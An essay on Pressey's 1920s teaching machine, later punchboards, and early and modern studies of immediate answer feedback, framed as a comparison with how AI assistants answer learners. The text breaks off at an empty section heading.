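# Pressey's Teaching Machine and the Evidence on Instant Feedback, Compared with AI Assistants

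## Pressey's machine and how it worked

Sidney Pressey (1888–1979) was an American psychologist who taught at Ohio State University from 1921 until he retired in 1959. In 1924, at the annual meeting of the American Psychological Association, he exhibited a machine about the size of a portable typewriter that presented multiple-choice questions one at a time and scored each answer as the student gave it. With a small lever raised, the machine kept each question in view until the student pressed the correct key. Histories of the teaching machine usually begin with this device. The MIT Press Reader's *Can the Classroom Ever Be Automated?* lists it first among twentieth-century inventions meant to automate instruction and give instant feedback. From the 1920s into the 1950s, Pressey and others tested whether instant scoring helped students learn.

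An AI assistant is a chat or agent system that runs on a large language model and answers users' questions within seconds. As with Pressey's machine, the question is whether a quick response leaves a person knowing more or only gets them through the task. Pressey's generation studied this with equipment so simple that they could say exactly what it contributed, which was to show whether an answer was right. An assistant can also supply the answer itself, an explanation and sometimes the whole piece of work, and any of these may be wrong. The old experiments therefore bear most directly on cases where a person tries something and gets an immediate response from the assistant. In this comparison, feedback means what the machine shows the user. AI developers also use the word for the ratings that people give a model's output, which the developers then use to train the model.

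### The machine of 1924

Pressey explained the device in a 1926 *School and Society* article, which the education writer Audrey Watters quotes at length on her site Hack Education. He started from the problem of scoring tests by hand, which had fallen to teachers and clerks as objective tests spread through American schools. He knew the testing business well, since by the mid-1920s he and his wife, Luella Cole, had more than a dozen standardised tests on the market and sold a couple of hundred thousand copies a year. He also had a personal motive. According to Ohio State University's *Sidney L Pressey, Psychology*, he had often been bored at school, where he felt he could learn the material alone faster than the teacher presented it.

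A small window showed a typed question with four possible answers. One of Pressey's examples asked which colony James Oglethorpe founded to help the poor debtors of England: Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland or Georgia. The student answered by pressing one of four keys beside the window, the fourth for Georgia.

A lever switched the machine between its test and teach settings. In the test setting, any key brought up the next question, but the counter at the back advanced only when the key was right. The teacher fed in the question sheet at the start, like paper into a typewriter, and read the score off the counter at the end. In the teach setting, only the right key brought up the next question, and the counter recorded every press. A perfect student would therefore score 30 on a thirty-question sheet in either setting, which was the highest possible score in the test setting and the lowest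 in the teach setting.

Secondary accounts give conflicting dates for Pressey's patents. According to the first patent itself, *Machine for Intelligence Tests* (1928), he applied for it on 30 January 1926 and received it on 22 May 1928. The machine it describes needs no electricity. A typewriter roller carries the question sheet, and a drum sits on the same shaft. For each question, the drum has a row of small metal fins, which the teacher slides along until the only gap is opposite the key for the right answer. Every key carries a spring-loaded plate that pushes toward the drum. If the student presses the right key, the plate passes through the gap and touches the drum, and as the key goes down it both turns the roller and advances the counter. If the student presses a wrong key, a fin blocks the plate, and the key does only one of these, depending on the position of a lever. In the test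 setting it turns the roller, and in the teach setting it advances the counter.

Two other parts of the machine prevented cheating. When a student pressed one key, rounded spacers behind the keys shifted and jammed the others, so nobody could press all four at once. A catch also made students complete any press they began, so they couldn't push each key halfway to feel for the right one.

Pressey also added an attachment he called the reward dial, which let the experimenter set the machine to dispense a piece of candy after a chosen number of correct answers. A 1964 film shows Pressey demonstrating it.

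In the teach setting, the student received what researchers now call right/wrong feedback, which shows only whether an answer is correct. Explanatory feedback also gives the reason. A student who pressed the key for Maryland saw the question stay in the window and could conclude that Maryland was wrong, but was not told who did found Maryland or why Georgia was the debtors' colony. Choosing repeatedly until the right option turns up is called answer-until-correct. Pressey thought its main advantage was speed, since students no longer had to wait several days for a marked paper. Psychologists of his time used the term "knowledge of results" for any report to learners on whether their responses were right. Later writers separate immediate feedback, which comes after an answer and before the next question, from delayed feedback, which gives the same information at any point from the end of the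 test to days afterwards.

### Later versions

Pressey applied for a second patent in June 1928 and received it on 4 March 1930. *Machine for intelligence tests* (Pressey, 1930) describes a simpler machine that took questions with five possible answers. The questions were now on a separate printed sheet in front of the student, and the window showed only the number of the current question. Instead of fins, the machine used a strip of perforated paper that the teacher wrapped around the drum, with one hole per question in the position of the right key. To change to a new test, the teacher changed the strip. In the teach setting, the number in the window stayed the same when a student pressed a wrong key, so the student knew to try again. The teacher could read the count through an opening in the side.

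In the new version, Pressey also changed the timing so that the drum and the counter turned only as the key rose after a press. He wanted springs to apply the same force however hard a pupil hit the key, and he wanted to prevent pupils from feeling whether a key was the right one as it went down. Pupils therefore had to complete a choice before finding out whether it was correct.

In a 1927 article, also in *School and Society*, Pressey described a machine for drilling facts such as multiplication tables. It cycled through a set of questions and dropped each one once the student had answered it correctly twice in a row, so practice time shifted toward what the student did not yet know. Two in a row was a sensible threshold, because a student guessing among four options would have only a one-in-sixteen chance of pressing the right key first on any question in both of the first two rounds.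 In a set of thirty questions, luck alone would remove about two in those rounds.

### Why Pressey expected the machine to teach

Psychologists in the 1920s explained learning by a few general laws about responses, many of them associated with Edward Thorndike of Columbia University. Pressey applied three to his machine. Under the law of recency, the response a person made last in a situation is the most likely to return. In the teach setting, the last key pressed for any question is always the right one, because that press brings up the next question. Under the law of frequency, the response a person has made most often is the most likely to return. Pressey argued that the right key would tend to be pressed most often, since nobody could move on without it. Under the law of effect, a satisfying result strengthens the response that led to it, and the candy was meant to provide that result.

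A student who has no idea of the answer to a four-option question, and who presses keys at random without repeating any, is equally likely to press the right key first, second, third or fourth. The student therefore needs (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5 presses on average. The right key is always pressed once, while any particular wrong key is pressed before it only half the time. The right key thus gets twice as many presses on average as any single wrong key, and to that extent Pressey's frequency argument is correct. But the three wrong keys together get an average of 1.5 presses, so most of a guesser's presses on the first run through are mistakes.

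The advantage shrinks or vanishes for other students. A student who forgets which keys they have tried, and so guesses afresh each time, needs four presses on average and hits every key equally often. A student who firmly believes a wrong answer presses that key first, then guesses among the other three. That key and the right key each get one press, so the law of frequency does not predict which one the student will learn. This student most needs correcting, but only the laws of recency and effect support Pressey's case here. The law of frequency helps more on later runs through the same sheet, if the student remembers enough to go straight to the right key.

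The same sums show what the counter measured. The table gives the average count for one four-option question, assuming the student never repeats a key.

| What the student knows | Chance that the first press is right | Average presses in the teach setting |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 1 | 1 |
| That two options are wrong | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| That one option is wrong | 1/3 | 2 |
| Nothing | 1/4 | 2.5 |
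| A wrong answer, held with confidence | 0 | 3 |

A student who knows 18 of the answers on a 30-question sheet and guesses the other 12 makes about 18 + (12 × 2.5) = 48 presses in the teach setting and scores about 18 + (12 ÷ 4) = 21 in the test setting. A teacher can estimate the number of guesses from the number of presses. Each guessed question adds an average of 1.5 presses to the minimum of 30, so 18 extra presses suggest about 12 guesses.

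Pressey held that counting repeated mistakes "appears decidedly to increase the significance of the score", and the table shows when this claim has merit. A student who has narrowed a question to two options and a student who knows nothing may both miss it on the first press, and in the test setting they then get the same score for it. In the teach setting, the first student needs fewer further presses on average. But if students either know an answer or know nothing about it, the number of extra presses depends only on luck and makes the score less precise. For the student with 18 known answers, chance gives an estimate based on the teach-setting count a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely numbers spread around their average) of about 2.6 questions, against 2.0 for an estimate based on the test-setting score. Pressey's claim for the teach setting as a test therefore depends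 on how much partial knowledge students have.

The Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner, who took up teaching machines in the 1950s, thought the theory behind Pressey's machines was their weak point. In *Teaching Machines*, Skinner (1958) wrote that theories of frequency and recency dealt with the conditions under which people remembered responses, and that the psychologists who held them took little interest in what motivated people to learn. He saw Pressey's devices mainly as tests for students who had already done some learning elsewhere, but he accepted that they also taught something by confirming right responses and weakening wrong ones.

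### Punchboards and chemical paper

The drum-and-ratchet machines cost money, and a class needed many of them. Pressey and other psychologists found ways to carry out the same answer-until-correct procedure with cardboard and paper.

In 1930 the psychologists H. J. Peterson and J. C. Peterson published a chemically treated answer sheet. Parry (1960), in *Teaching machines*, a master's thesis at Boston University, describes the principle, which Pressey also used. The space for each correct answer changed colour when the student marked it with a special ink, while the ink left an opaque mark on the other spaces. The student saw immediately whether the choice was right, and the teacher could see every wrong choice on the sheet.

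Pressey's punchboard, which he developed in the 1940s, needed only a pencil. The small board had a row of holes for each question, with one hole for each option. The student pushed the pencil point into the hole for the chosen answer. Beneath the top plate lay a paper answer slip, and beneath the slip a key plate with holes only at the right answers. The pencil stopped almost at once at a wrong answer, but broke through the paper and went deep at the right one. The student then moved to the next question. The slip recorded each wrong choice as a pencil mark and each right one as a hole, as Parry notes.

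Others had the same idea. Richard Wistar, an inventor from Oakland, California, patented a version made from one sheet of paper, cut, folded into six layers and glued (*Device for recording answers to examination questions*, 1951). The student pushed a small printed disc through the top layer, and it sank two layers deep for a wrong answer and almost to the bottom of the card for a right one. Wistar stressed low cost because each card was thrown away after one test. He also thought the device was valuable because a student who finds the right answer at once will not go away with the wrong one in mind.

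Like the original machine, all of these devices let students copy, meaning they can take the correct answer from the device without first trying to produce it. A student at Pressey's machine could press keys one to four in order, without reading the questions, and finish a thirty-question sheet in about 75 presses if the right answers were spread evenly across the keys. An honest student who guessed every answer would have the same count. The machine's locks stopped students from reading the answers off the mechanism, but did not stop them from pressing keys without thinking.

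Designers of the next generation worried less about this. By the early 1960s, according to EdTech Books' *Programmed Instruction*, many had dropped the machines and printed their lessons as books, so readers had to stop themselves from looking ahead at the answers. Parry reports that two of these designers, Lloyd Homme and Robert Glaser, answered the charge that their own book made cheating easy by arguing that a well-prepared lesson gave students little reason to cheat. They also conceded that nobody really knew how much that kind of cheating harmed learning.

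### Failure on the market

Pressey spent the second half of the 1920s trying to get his machine, which he named the Automatic Teacher, into production. This account comes from a 2004 article by the historian Stephen Petrina, which Watters summarises on Hack Education. From December 1925 Pressey approached publishers and makers of typewriters and adding machines, then makers of scientific instruments. In 1926 he tried at least six Midwestern manufacturers, but none were interested. In 1929 he signed a contract with the W. M. Welch Manufacturing Company of Chicago, and offered to give up his royalties on two hundred machines if the company kept the price at five dollars. Welch's sales manager thought fifteen dollars was more realistic, because he doubted that schools would quickly buy anything that depended on reforming the classroom. Pressey kept asking for design changes, which delayed manufacture,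 and late in 1929 he had a breakdown.

The machines shipped in April 1930 at $15 each, more than half of the average $29.27 a year that American schools then spent on each pupil. Welch stopped production with 69 of the 250 machines unsold. Marketplace's *1924* (2014), a short item from the American business news programme, gives a lower sales figure of 160 but cites no source, and Petrina's more detailed account deserves more weight. Sources also disagree about the price. A 1961 US Air Force survey, which Watters used to compile a list of devices on teachingmachin.es (2018), records the Automatic Teacher as a 1932 machine that cost $35.

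Writers explain the failure in different ways. The MIT Press Reader blames the Great Depression, which surely hurt sales in 1930 but cannot explain why manufacturers turned Pressey down in 1926. Skinner thought that education was not ready and that the machines' limits probably also played a part. Petrina, quoted in Atlas Obscura's *Objects of Intrigue*, thought educators did not understand the value of automating teaching. Pressey hoped the Depression might help his cause by forcing schools to think about efficiency. In a 1932 article that predicted an "industrial revolution" in education, he argued that machines would take over the drudgery of drill and marking and leave teachers free to teach.

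That same year, Pressey wrote in *School and Society* that he had learned from bitter experience how little one person could accomplish alone, and that he was "regretfully dropping further work on these problems". He later resumed the work, and the Air Force survey credits him with a Drum Tutor built with the US Navy's Special Devices Center in 1945, a punch-card device that he and a colleague, C. Willey, made with IBM in 1958, and a commercial punchboard in 1959.

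By then Skinner had revived the field. According to Watters in *The Engineered Student*, Skinner watched a lesson and decided that it broke two of his principles of learning, because the pupils did not find out at once whether an answer was right and all of them had to work at the same pace. Pressey had made both complaints thirty years earlier. Skinner built his first machines in 1954, and four years later he wrote in *Science* that Pressey seemed to have been the first to emphasise immediate feedback in education. Skinner objected to multiple choice, so his machines had students write their answers, and they led students through long sequences of very small steps. They became far better known than Pressey's Automatic Teacher. In 1964 Pressey wrote that "much seems very wrong" with then-current attempts at automatic instruction.

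### Terms for measuring what a device does

Pressey's counter recorded performance while the student was using the machine. A falling count from one run to the next might mean that the student had learned the history of the colonies, or had learned only that key four was the answer to question seven. To tell these apart, researchers give an unassisted test, which students take later without the machine or assistant. The result can still overstate the device's benefit if the test repeats the practised questions word for word, because students may recognise them. Transfer means success on questions that differ from the ones practised. For example, a pupil who has drilled 7 × 8 shows transfer by working out the cost of seven tickets at eight dollars each.

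Reliance is acting on a machine's answer instead of one's own, and over-reliance is doing so when the machine is wrong. Over-reliance was hardly a problem with Pressey's machine, because the answer key was as accurate as the teacher who set the fins. The danger was copying. One remedy for both problems is an answer-first design, in which the user must commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Pressey's teach setting came close to this, since nothing happened until the student pressed a key, though the machine responded to a careless press just as it did to a considered one. An AI assistant normally answers a question without requiring the user to try first.

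To compare experiments that used different tests, researchers convert the results to effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose that a class with punchboards averages 24 on a 30-question final test, a class without them averages 21, and the standard deviation is 6. The effect size is (24 − 21) ÷ 6 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with a punchboard did better than about 69 per cent of the students without one. If the students had been more alike in ability and the standard deviation had been 3, the same three-point difference would have given an effect size of 1.0.

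## Classroom comparisons from the 1930s to the 1950s

Between 1931 and the end of the 1950s, psychologists ran at least ten comparisons between students who used self-scoring devices and students who did not, most of them in American college courses. Nearly all reported that the device users learned more. If the other students got no feedback, such a comparison tests whether checking answers helps at all. Testing whether faster feedback helps requires giving the other students the same feedback later, and few of the early experimenters did that.

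### The first experiments

The Peterson brothers, who had devised the chemically treated answer sheet, published their experiment in 1931. They divided an elementary psychology class into two groups with equal results on an earlier psychology test. Both groups read for information, using multiple-choice questions as a guide. One group marked its answers on the treated paper, which showed at once whether each was right, while the other had only the questions. The Petersons ran five comparisons and swapped the groups' roles during the series, so that a hidden difference in ability would not always favour the device.

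The self-checking group gained more in all five. On average, it gained 2.4 to 3 times as much information as the group that had only the questions. The advantage was almost as large when the final test reworded the questions and asked students to complete a statement instead of choosing an option, so the students had learned more than which option to mark.

A ratio of gains can make a modest difference look dramatic. If one group improves from 10 to 12 on a forty-question test and the other from 10 to 16, the second has gained three times as much, but the difference is four questions. The ratio cannot be converted to an effect size without the spread of scores. The Petersons also compared feedback with no feedback, since readers without the treated paper had to find their own mistakes in the text. The experiment therefore supports checking one's answers, but it does not show that immediate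 feedback is better than delayed feedback.

James Little used the machines throughout a university course, which he believed nobody had done before, and published the results in the *Journal of Experimental Education* in 1934. Fourteen sections of an educational psychology course took part. The course had fourteen units, each with two thirty-question true–false tests. Six sections took the tests in the ordinary way and received their scores the next day. Four sections used a device that scored each test as soon as the student finished it. The other four used a modified version of Pressey's drill machine, which showed after every answer whether it was right. It also let students correct their errors later, although only their first answers counted towards the grade.

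Little measured more carefully than most of those who followed him. He gave every section a 140-question pretest at the start of the term and used a university intelligence test to check that the groups were comparable. His main outcome was the combined score on two 100-question examinations with five options per question, which had a reliability of 0.92 (1 would be perfect consistency). He also set three broad essay questions. Both kinds of machine section did markedly better than the ordinary sections, and students who usually scored in the lower half of the class gained the most.

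The machine sections got faster results, but any student in them who scored below a B also had to take a make-up test, and the average of the two marks became the grade. A student with the same score in an ordinary section had no second test to study for. Little accordingly credited quick results together with the chance to correct deficiencies, and his design could not separate their effects. True–false questions also suited the drill machine's bare right/wrong signal, because a student who learns that "true" was wrong knows that the answer is "false". With four or five options, learning that an answer was wrong rules out only one of them.

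### Strong students and the hours they saved

In the late 1940s two psychologists used punchboards to move able students through a course faster. Leslie Briggs (1947) placed superior students in intensive seminar classes and gave them punchboards to test themselves. He paired each with a regular-class student of the same sex and similar intelligence and grade average. Barry Jensen (1949) had 24 mature, superior students work through educational psychology on their own in a laboratory, with practice tests on punchboards. He compared their final grades with those in 27 regular sections. The table shows the percentage of students who received each grade.

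| Final grade | Briggs: seminar students | Briggs: paired students in regular classes | Jensen: laboratory students | Jensen: regular sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 17 | 54 | 10 |
| B | 38 | 32 | 13 | 18 |
| C | 32 | 41 | 33 | 42 |
| D | 3 | 7 | 0 | 19 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

With an A counted as 4 and an E as 0, Briggs's seminar students averaged 2.85 and their matched partners 2.53, an effect size of about 0.35. Jensen's laboratory students averaged 3.2 and the regular sections just under 2, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations of the regular sections' grades. The two courses may have differed in other ways, but Jensen did not match his students, so much of his gap probably reflects ability and drive they already had.

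Both psychologists were at least as interested in how much time students saved. Jensen's students covered the material much more quickly, and two-thirds of them used the time they saved for part-time jobs, extra courses or other activities. Nearly all of Briggs's students reported carrying extra academic and outside work without harm to their health or social lives. The largest saving was in Pressey's research. According to Cragun (1961), whose Utah State University master's thesis, *The Teaching Machine as a Study Aid at the College Level*, reviews these studies, Pressey found that superior students with punchboards did superior work in about 60 per cent fewer class hours.

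Fewer class hours do not necessarily mean less study, because a student who attends fewer classes may read more at home. The saving also cannot all be credited to the punchboard, because the colleges had selected able students and excused them from the ordinary timetable. Such students might have saved many of the same hours with a good textbook and permission to take the examination early. Measuring the punchboard's effect would have required a second group of equally strong students on the same fast schedule without it. Briggs and Jensen did show that selected students could finish a course quickly, with self-scoring tests as one of their aids, and still earn good grades.

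### Pressey's condition

Most of the other early evidence came from Pressey's own university. In a 1950 article in the *Journal of Psychology*, he reviewed about twenty-five years of work with self-scoring devices. The experiments he described used material ranging from nonsense syllables to technical subjects for naval officer trainees. According to Cragun's summary, students who took a series of self-instructional tests on punchboards throughout the term did substantially better than students who did not. Pressey wrote that the gains extended to understanding of the whole topic and even to related topics.

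He limited this claim to tests used systematically, "as an integral part of the teaching method". Students who used the device only now and then gained much less. This is plausible, since a student who checks a few answers twice a term has few chances to correct mistakes. But the condition makes the claim hard to test. Students who use a punchboard every week answer more questions and spend more time on the subject than those who use it twice, so they would gain more even if the speed of scoring made no difference. And unless an experimenter decides in advance how much use counts as systematic, any disappointing result can be blamed on unsystematic use.

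Three Ohio State dissertations from 1950 and 1951 show in more detail what the practice tests did. Avery Stephens let one section of an educational psychology course take practice tests on the Drum Tutor, a machine Pressey had built with the Navy. Students in that section had lower general ability and weaker college records than those in the comparison sections, but they scored higher on the midterms and the final examination, both on questions repeated or rephrased from the practice tests and on new ones. Selection cannot explain this result, because the stronger students were in the other sections, but extra practice can, because only one section took the practice tests. Stephens also ran a more controlled comparison with vocabulary and nonsense syllables, and found that students learned most when they had to stay with a question until they got it right.

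Robert Jones studied which questions produced the gains. He gave punchboard practice tests to educational psychology classes and repeated some of the questions on a midterm examination. The punchboard classes outdid the comparison classes by 74 per cent on one question and by 20 per cent or more on a dozen others. They did slightly worse on a few, which Jones judged too easy and a little confusing. The useful questions were hard at first but posed a clear and important problem. Few questions met that standard, and most of the gains were connected with only one of a question's options. The average gain from immediate feedback therefore depends heavily on how the questions are written, and the device has little to correct when students already know most of the answers.

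Daryl Severin found that students learned as much from questions with two options as from questions with four. A week after practice, students who had taken the test twice on the punchboard knew no more than those who had taken it once. That result counts against the law of frequency, under which a second run should have strengthened the right answers. It also suggests that students benefit from a punchboard mostly the first time, when it shows them their mistakes.

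The Ohio State studies did not settle which students the devices helped most. In Little's earlier study, the lower half of the class gained the most, and Jones reported that weaker students gained more when he encouraged them to do extra work with the punchboard. Larger gains among weak students should bring a class's scores closer together, but Pressey found a wider range of scores among punchboard users than among other students. Cragun points out that the range is a poor measure of spread because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores.

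### Angell's chemistry students

George Angell's experiment, published in the *Journal of Educational Research* in 1949, comes closest to testing immediacy itself. It used a punchboard that Angell and Maurice Troyer had described the year before, which showed a red spot when the student punched the right hole. According to Cragun, two groups in a freshman college chemistry course took the same three mid-term quizzes at the same time and in the same place. One group answered on punchboards and learned the result of each answer at once, while the other learned its results the following day. On that day, both groups also discussed the quiz in detail. At the end of the course, all the students sat a final examination on the material.

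The punchboard group did significantly better on the final, by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce. Cragun gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Angell also found that the punchboard students preferred taking quizzes this way and saw them as a chance to learn.

The design avoids several problems that cast doubt on Little's and Jensen's results. Both groups answered the same number of questions, so extra testing cannot account for the difference. Both also found out which answers were right, unlike the Petersons' comparison group. Because both groups discussed the quizzes, the study compared the punchboard with a reasonable form of ordinary teaching.

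But the punchboard students received feedback twice, first from the board and then in the discussion, while the others received it once. To separate speed from repetition, Angell would have needed a third group that used the punchboards without the discussion. Without one, the result shows only that instant scoring followed by a discussion beat a discussion alone. The punchboard students also had to keep choosing until they found the right answer, while the others answered once. This made them think again about every question they had missed, which might have helped even if the feedback had come later.

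The two kinds of feedback may also have worked together. Students who left the quiz knowing which items they had missed could look them up that evening and bring questions to the discussion. Students in the other group got their scores and the explanations on the same day. If this explains the advantage, the punchboard helped because good teaching followed it, and its right/wrong signal alone might have helped little. Later experiments in the same subject also cast doubt on the value of speed. Tabachneck found that freshman chemistry students retained more when test feedback came after about twenty minutes than when it came within two seconds.

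### Freeman's examinations

In the late 1950s the psychologist James Freeman ran a series of studies with an electric punchboard, on which a light glowed when the student touched a stylus to the right answer. Unlike Angell's comparison students, Freeman's received no feedback on their answers, so his studies test whether the device's signal taught anything, not whether the speed of feedback mattered. Cragun reports four results.

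In one study, students took two scheduled examinations on the punchboard, about four weeks apart, while a matched group took them without feedback. Freeman did not state what he had matched the groups on. On a later final examination, the punchboard students did no better than the matched group on the material they had received feedback on. In another phase, a group scored higher on final-examination questions that had carried feedback earlier than on those that had not, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

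Freeman then gave two matched groups a test and repeated it two days later. The students who had received feedback improved by an average of 5 points, and the others by 0.15. The difference of nearly 5 points is more useful than the ratio of about thirty to one, which means little because the second figure is so close to zero. Taking the test without finding out the answers taught the comparison group almost nothing, at least over two days, so the other group's gain came from the feedback.

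Two details in this study are reasons for caution. The feedback group also scored higher than the comparison group the first time they took the test. A student sees the light only after answering, so it cannot have helped with that question. Either earlier questions revealed the answers to later ones, or the groups were not equal to begin with. The difference in gains was significant, but the overall difference between the two conditions was not.

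Freeman's fourth result was that students who had practised with feedback on multiple-choice questions did better than the comparison group on later multiple-choice questions, but not significantly better on questions that required them to write the answer. The Petersons had found nearly the same advantage on completion questions as on multiple choice. Their students used the device while reading and could go back to the text to see why an answer was wrong, whereas Freeman's students got the feedback during an examination. That may be why the Petersons' students learned to write the answers while Freeman's learned to recognise the right option, but no experimenter of the time tested this explanation.

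Freeman's studies found a clear gain when students met the same questions again within two days, but none on the final examination weeks later. He suggested three reasons. The students might have had too little practice with feedback. The final questions were not identical to the earlier ones, so the students had to transfer what they had learned. And he had not arranged the earlier test questions in a planned teaching sequence, which he considered crucial. We cannot tell from these studies which reason is right, because the final differed from the two-day retest in both wording and delay.

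Pressey's condition of systematic use could also explain the result, since two examinations four weeks apart do not meet it. But Angell's students used their punchboards for only three quizzes and still did better on a final covering the course. The main difference may be that Angell's students went over the same questions with a teacher the next day.

### What the designs cannot separate

By 1961 the weaknesses of this research were well known. Cragun lists poor experimental control, too little attention to what students already knew, unequal groups at the start, and a failure to control for motivation, novelty and study time. Nearly every study also tested a different question in a different way, so the results could seldom confirm each other. Not every criticism applies to every study. The Petersons swapped their groups, Angell gave both groups the same quizzes, and Little measured prior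 knowledge, but no single study dealt with all of the problems.

Extra testing was the most common confound. Briggs, Jensen, Pressey and Stephens all gave their device users practice tests, and students who answer more questions usually learn more even without a device. In a 1951 study by Mildred Fitch and two colleagues, 97 students took monthly examinations and another 186 took the same examinations plus a ten-minute quiz every week. The students with weekly quizzes averaged 62.7 on the examinations, and the others averaged 55.5. *The Effect of Testing on Achievement*, a list of results from a century of studies, gives this difference an effect size of 0.74. It includes ten studies of test frequency published between 1930 and 1959, with effect sizes from −0.80 to 4.52 and a median of about 0.39. More frequent quizzes alone might therefore have produced an effect as large as Briggs's 0.35.

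An experiment on American soldiers during the Second World War shows that answering can help even when no device scores the answers. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield used filmstrips to teach two groups of Signal Corps men the military phonetic alphabet. The filmstrips differed only in the review sections, where one group recited the names and the other only watched. The men who recited recalled an average of 17.6 of the 26 names within two seconds of seeing the letter, and the others recalled 12.6. A punchboard also makes a student answer, so a class that uses one should be compared with a class that answers the same questions on plain paper, as the Petersons, Angell and Freeman all did.

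Study time raises a similar problem. Little's students went back to their books for make-up tests, and Jones's weaker students did extra work by design. Neither gain can be credited to the device without knowing how much students would have gained from the same hours of ordinary revision. Nearly all the students in these college studies also had lectures and textbooks, so the devices supplemented other teaching, as Skinner noted of Pressey's machines.

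Some of the gains may have occurred only because students recognized repeated questions. Freeman's clearest gain was on a test that students had seen two days before, and Jones found his largest advantages on questions taken directly from the practice tests. The evidence of wider learning comes mainly from the Petersons' reworded questions, Stephens's new ones and Pressey's general statement.

The Harvard psychologist Douglas Porter's classification of teaching devices helps explain how students could do well on repeated questions without learning the subject. In a 1957 critical review of the research, Porter divided the devices into three classes. As Parry describes them, stimulus devices such as films present material but give students no way to practise a response. Response devices such as typewriters let students practise but supply no subject matter. Stimulus-response devices do both,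 and Porter included the punchboard among them. Parry noted that a device can change class depending on how people use it. Students could memorise the pattern of holes on a punchboard without looking at the questions, and the board would then be only a response device.

The effects of novelty and self-selection are harder to judge. When Howard Jones and Michael Sawyer tried the Angell–Troyer board in a freshman citizenship course at Syracuse University, its users scored higher on examinations, and more than four in five said they liked it. They felt that they learned during the test, took more care and guessed less. Jones and Sawyer thought this enjoyment might be the board's most important value. If so, part of the benefit could fade as the board became routine, and a one-term study might overstate the benefit to a school over several years.

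Porter later looked for such fading in an experiment in which second- and sixth-grade children learned spelling from a machine. Cragun reports that the children did as well in the second half as in the first and outperformed classes taught in the usual way. This is some evidence against a novelty effect, though it comes from children learning to spell with a different device.

Self-selection is most serious in Jensen's study, where students who were already superior and highly motivated took a route that suited them. Pressey advised running experiments with comparison groups in conditions as normal as possible, and he thought large college courses with many sections were ideal for this. Randomly assigning students within those sections would have dealt with self-selection, and giving every group the same questions, study time and final test would have dealt with most of the other problems.

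## Laboratory experiments that took feedback apart

A student using a punchboard reads several wrong answers alongside the right one, responds before seeing the result, sees it at once, and keeps choosing until the choice is right. Any of these features could help or hinder learning, and the classroom comparisons usually tested all four together. Around 1960, psychologists began to vary them one at a time. This gave them more control, but the lessons were short and most of the subjects were college students learning facts.

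### Wrong options and the errors they leave behind

Skinner objected to multiple choice because he wanted students to recall an answer, not just recognise it among the options. He also pointed out that a good multiple-choice question needs plausible wrong answers, which he believed strengthened responses the teacher did not want. His own lessons moved in steps so small that he expected students to make almost no mistakes. To teach a third- or fourth-grade pupil to spell "manufacture", his machine presented six frames. The pupil copied the whole word, then the part it shares with "factory", then the part it shares with "manual". Two frames each asked for a missing letter that occurs twice in the word, and the last asked for the whole word in a sentence.

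According to Cragun, Pressey replied that some students could skip steps and that errors might sometimes help people learn. An experimenter can test part of this disagreement by checking whether students who choose a wrong option and then find out it is wrong are more likely to give that answer later.

In 1960 the psychologists Kaess and Zeaman tested the effect of wrong options on a punchboard like Pressey's. On the first run, some students had only the right answer to punch, while others also had up to four wrong options. On later runs everyone had five options. Students who had started with more wrong options made more errors afterwards, as Skinner would have predicted. But students with only one option were in effect told the answer, so the experiment also compared being told the answer with searching for it.

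Part of the trouble may be that people tend to repeat their earlier choices. Thorndike had asked people to pick English translations of Spanish words from five options, and found that they repeated a choice he had called wrong about as often as chance would predict. Lahey and Verplanck, in *Contiguity and reinforcement factors in multiple-choice verbal learning*, ran a version of this experiment with 48 Tennessee undergraduates who did not know German. Each German word came with five English words, none of which was its real translation, and the experimenters picked the "right" one at random. Half the students heard "right" or "wrong" after each choice, and half heard nothing.

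The students who heard nothing repeated their choices far more often than the one time in five expected by chance, and more often than the other students repeated choices called right. Students repeated choices called wrong about one time in five. So choosing an option was enough to make students favour it, and hearing "wrong" removed that preference but did not teach them to avoid the option. If it had, the figure would have fallen below one in five. The silent condition may exaggerate the effect, because those students had no reason to change their minds. The task also gave students nothing to reason from.

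Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007), in *The Effect of Type and Timing of Feedback on Learning*, measured wrong answers with more natural material. Students at Washington University in St. Louis read twelve passages of about 300 words each, then played Pac-Man for five minutes so that they could not hold the facts in mind. Next they took a multiple-choice test with six options per question. On the final test, they typed their answers without any options. The psychologists counted how often a student typed one of the wrong options from the earlier test.

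Students typed one of the prepared wrong answers 18 per cent of the time even on questions that had not appeared in the first test, because the psychologists had chosen plausible ones. After a multiple-choice test without feedback, the figure was 20 per cent a day later in one experiment and 26 per cent a week later in another. Only the second increase was statistically significant. With feedback, the figures fell to 9 and 13 per cent. Skinner was therefore right to worry about multiple-choice tests that leave errors uncorrected, but Pressey's teach setting ended every question with the right answer.

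More recent work supports Pressey's suggestion that errors can help. In some experiments, students answer questions about material they have not yet studied, so most of their answers are wrong. Pan and Carpenter (2023) reviewed this research and concluded that such questions can improve learning if students can then study the correct answers. Chan, St. Hilaire and Ahn (2024) also describe guessing before study as a way to improve learning. Because these results concern guesses made before a lesson, they do not show that adding more wrong options to a question would help.

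Skinner also rejected multiple choice because he thought students should practise recall, which led researchers to compare choosing answers with writing them. In *Results of Initial Experiment in Automated Teaching*, Coulson and Silberman taught psychology to eight groups of ten junior college students, using teaching machines that people operated by hand. The groups differed in whether students chose or wrote their answers, in the size of the steps, and in whether students could skip items. All took a written test after the session and again three weeks later. Choosing took less time than writing, and the scores did not differ significantly. Small steps took longer but produced higher scores, which supports Skinner's use of them.

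The experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for writing. Each comparison was between two groups of 40 students, so a difference had to reach roughly 0.45 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Edward Fry, whose study Cragun summarises, found that students who had practised by writing did better on questions that required a written answer, but no better on multiple-choice questions. Freeman had found a corresponding limit among students who practised only with multiple choice.

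Kang, McDermott and Roediger (2007) found that a short-answer test helped students remember more than a multiple-choice test did, but only when they received the correct answers afterwards. This is probably because students who could not recall an answer learned nothing from the question without feedback. A teacher who asks for written answers therefore has more reason to supply the correct ones than one who uses multiple choice.

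### Seeing the answer before responding

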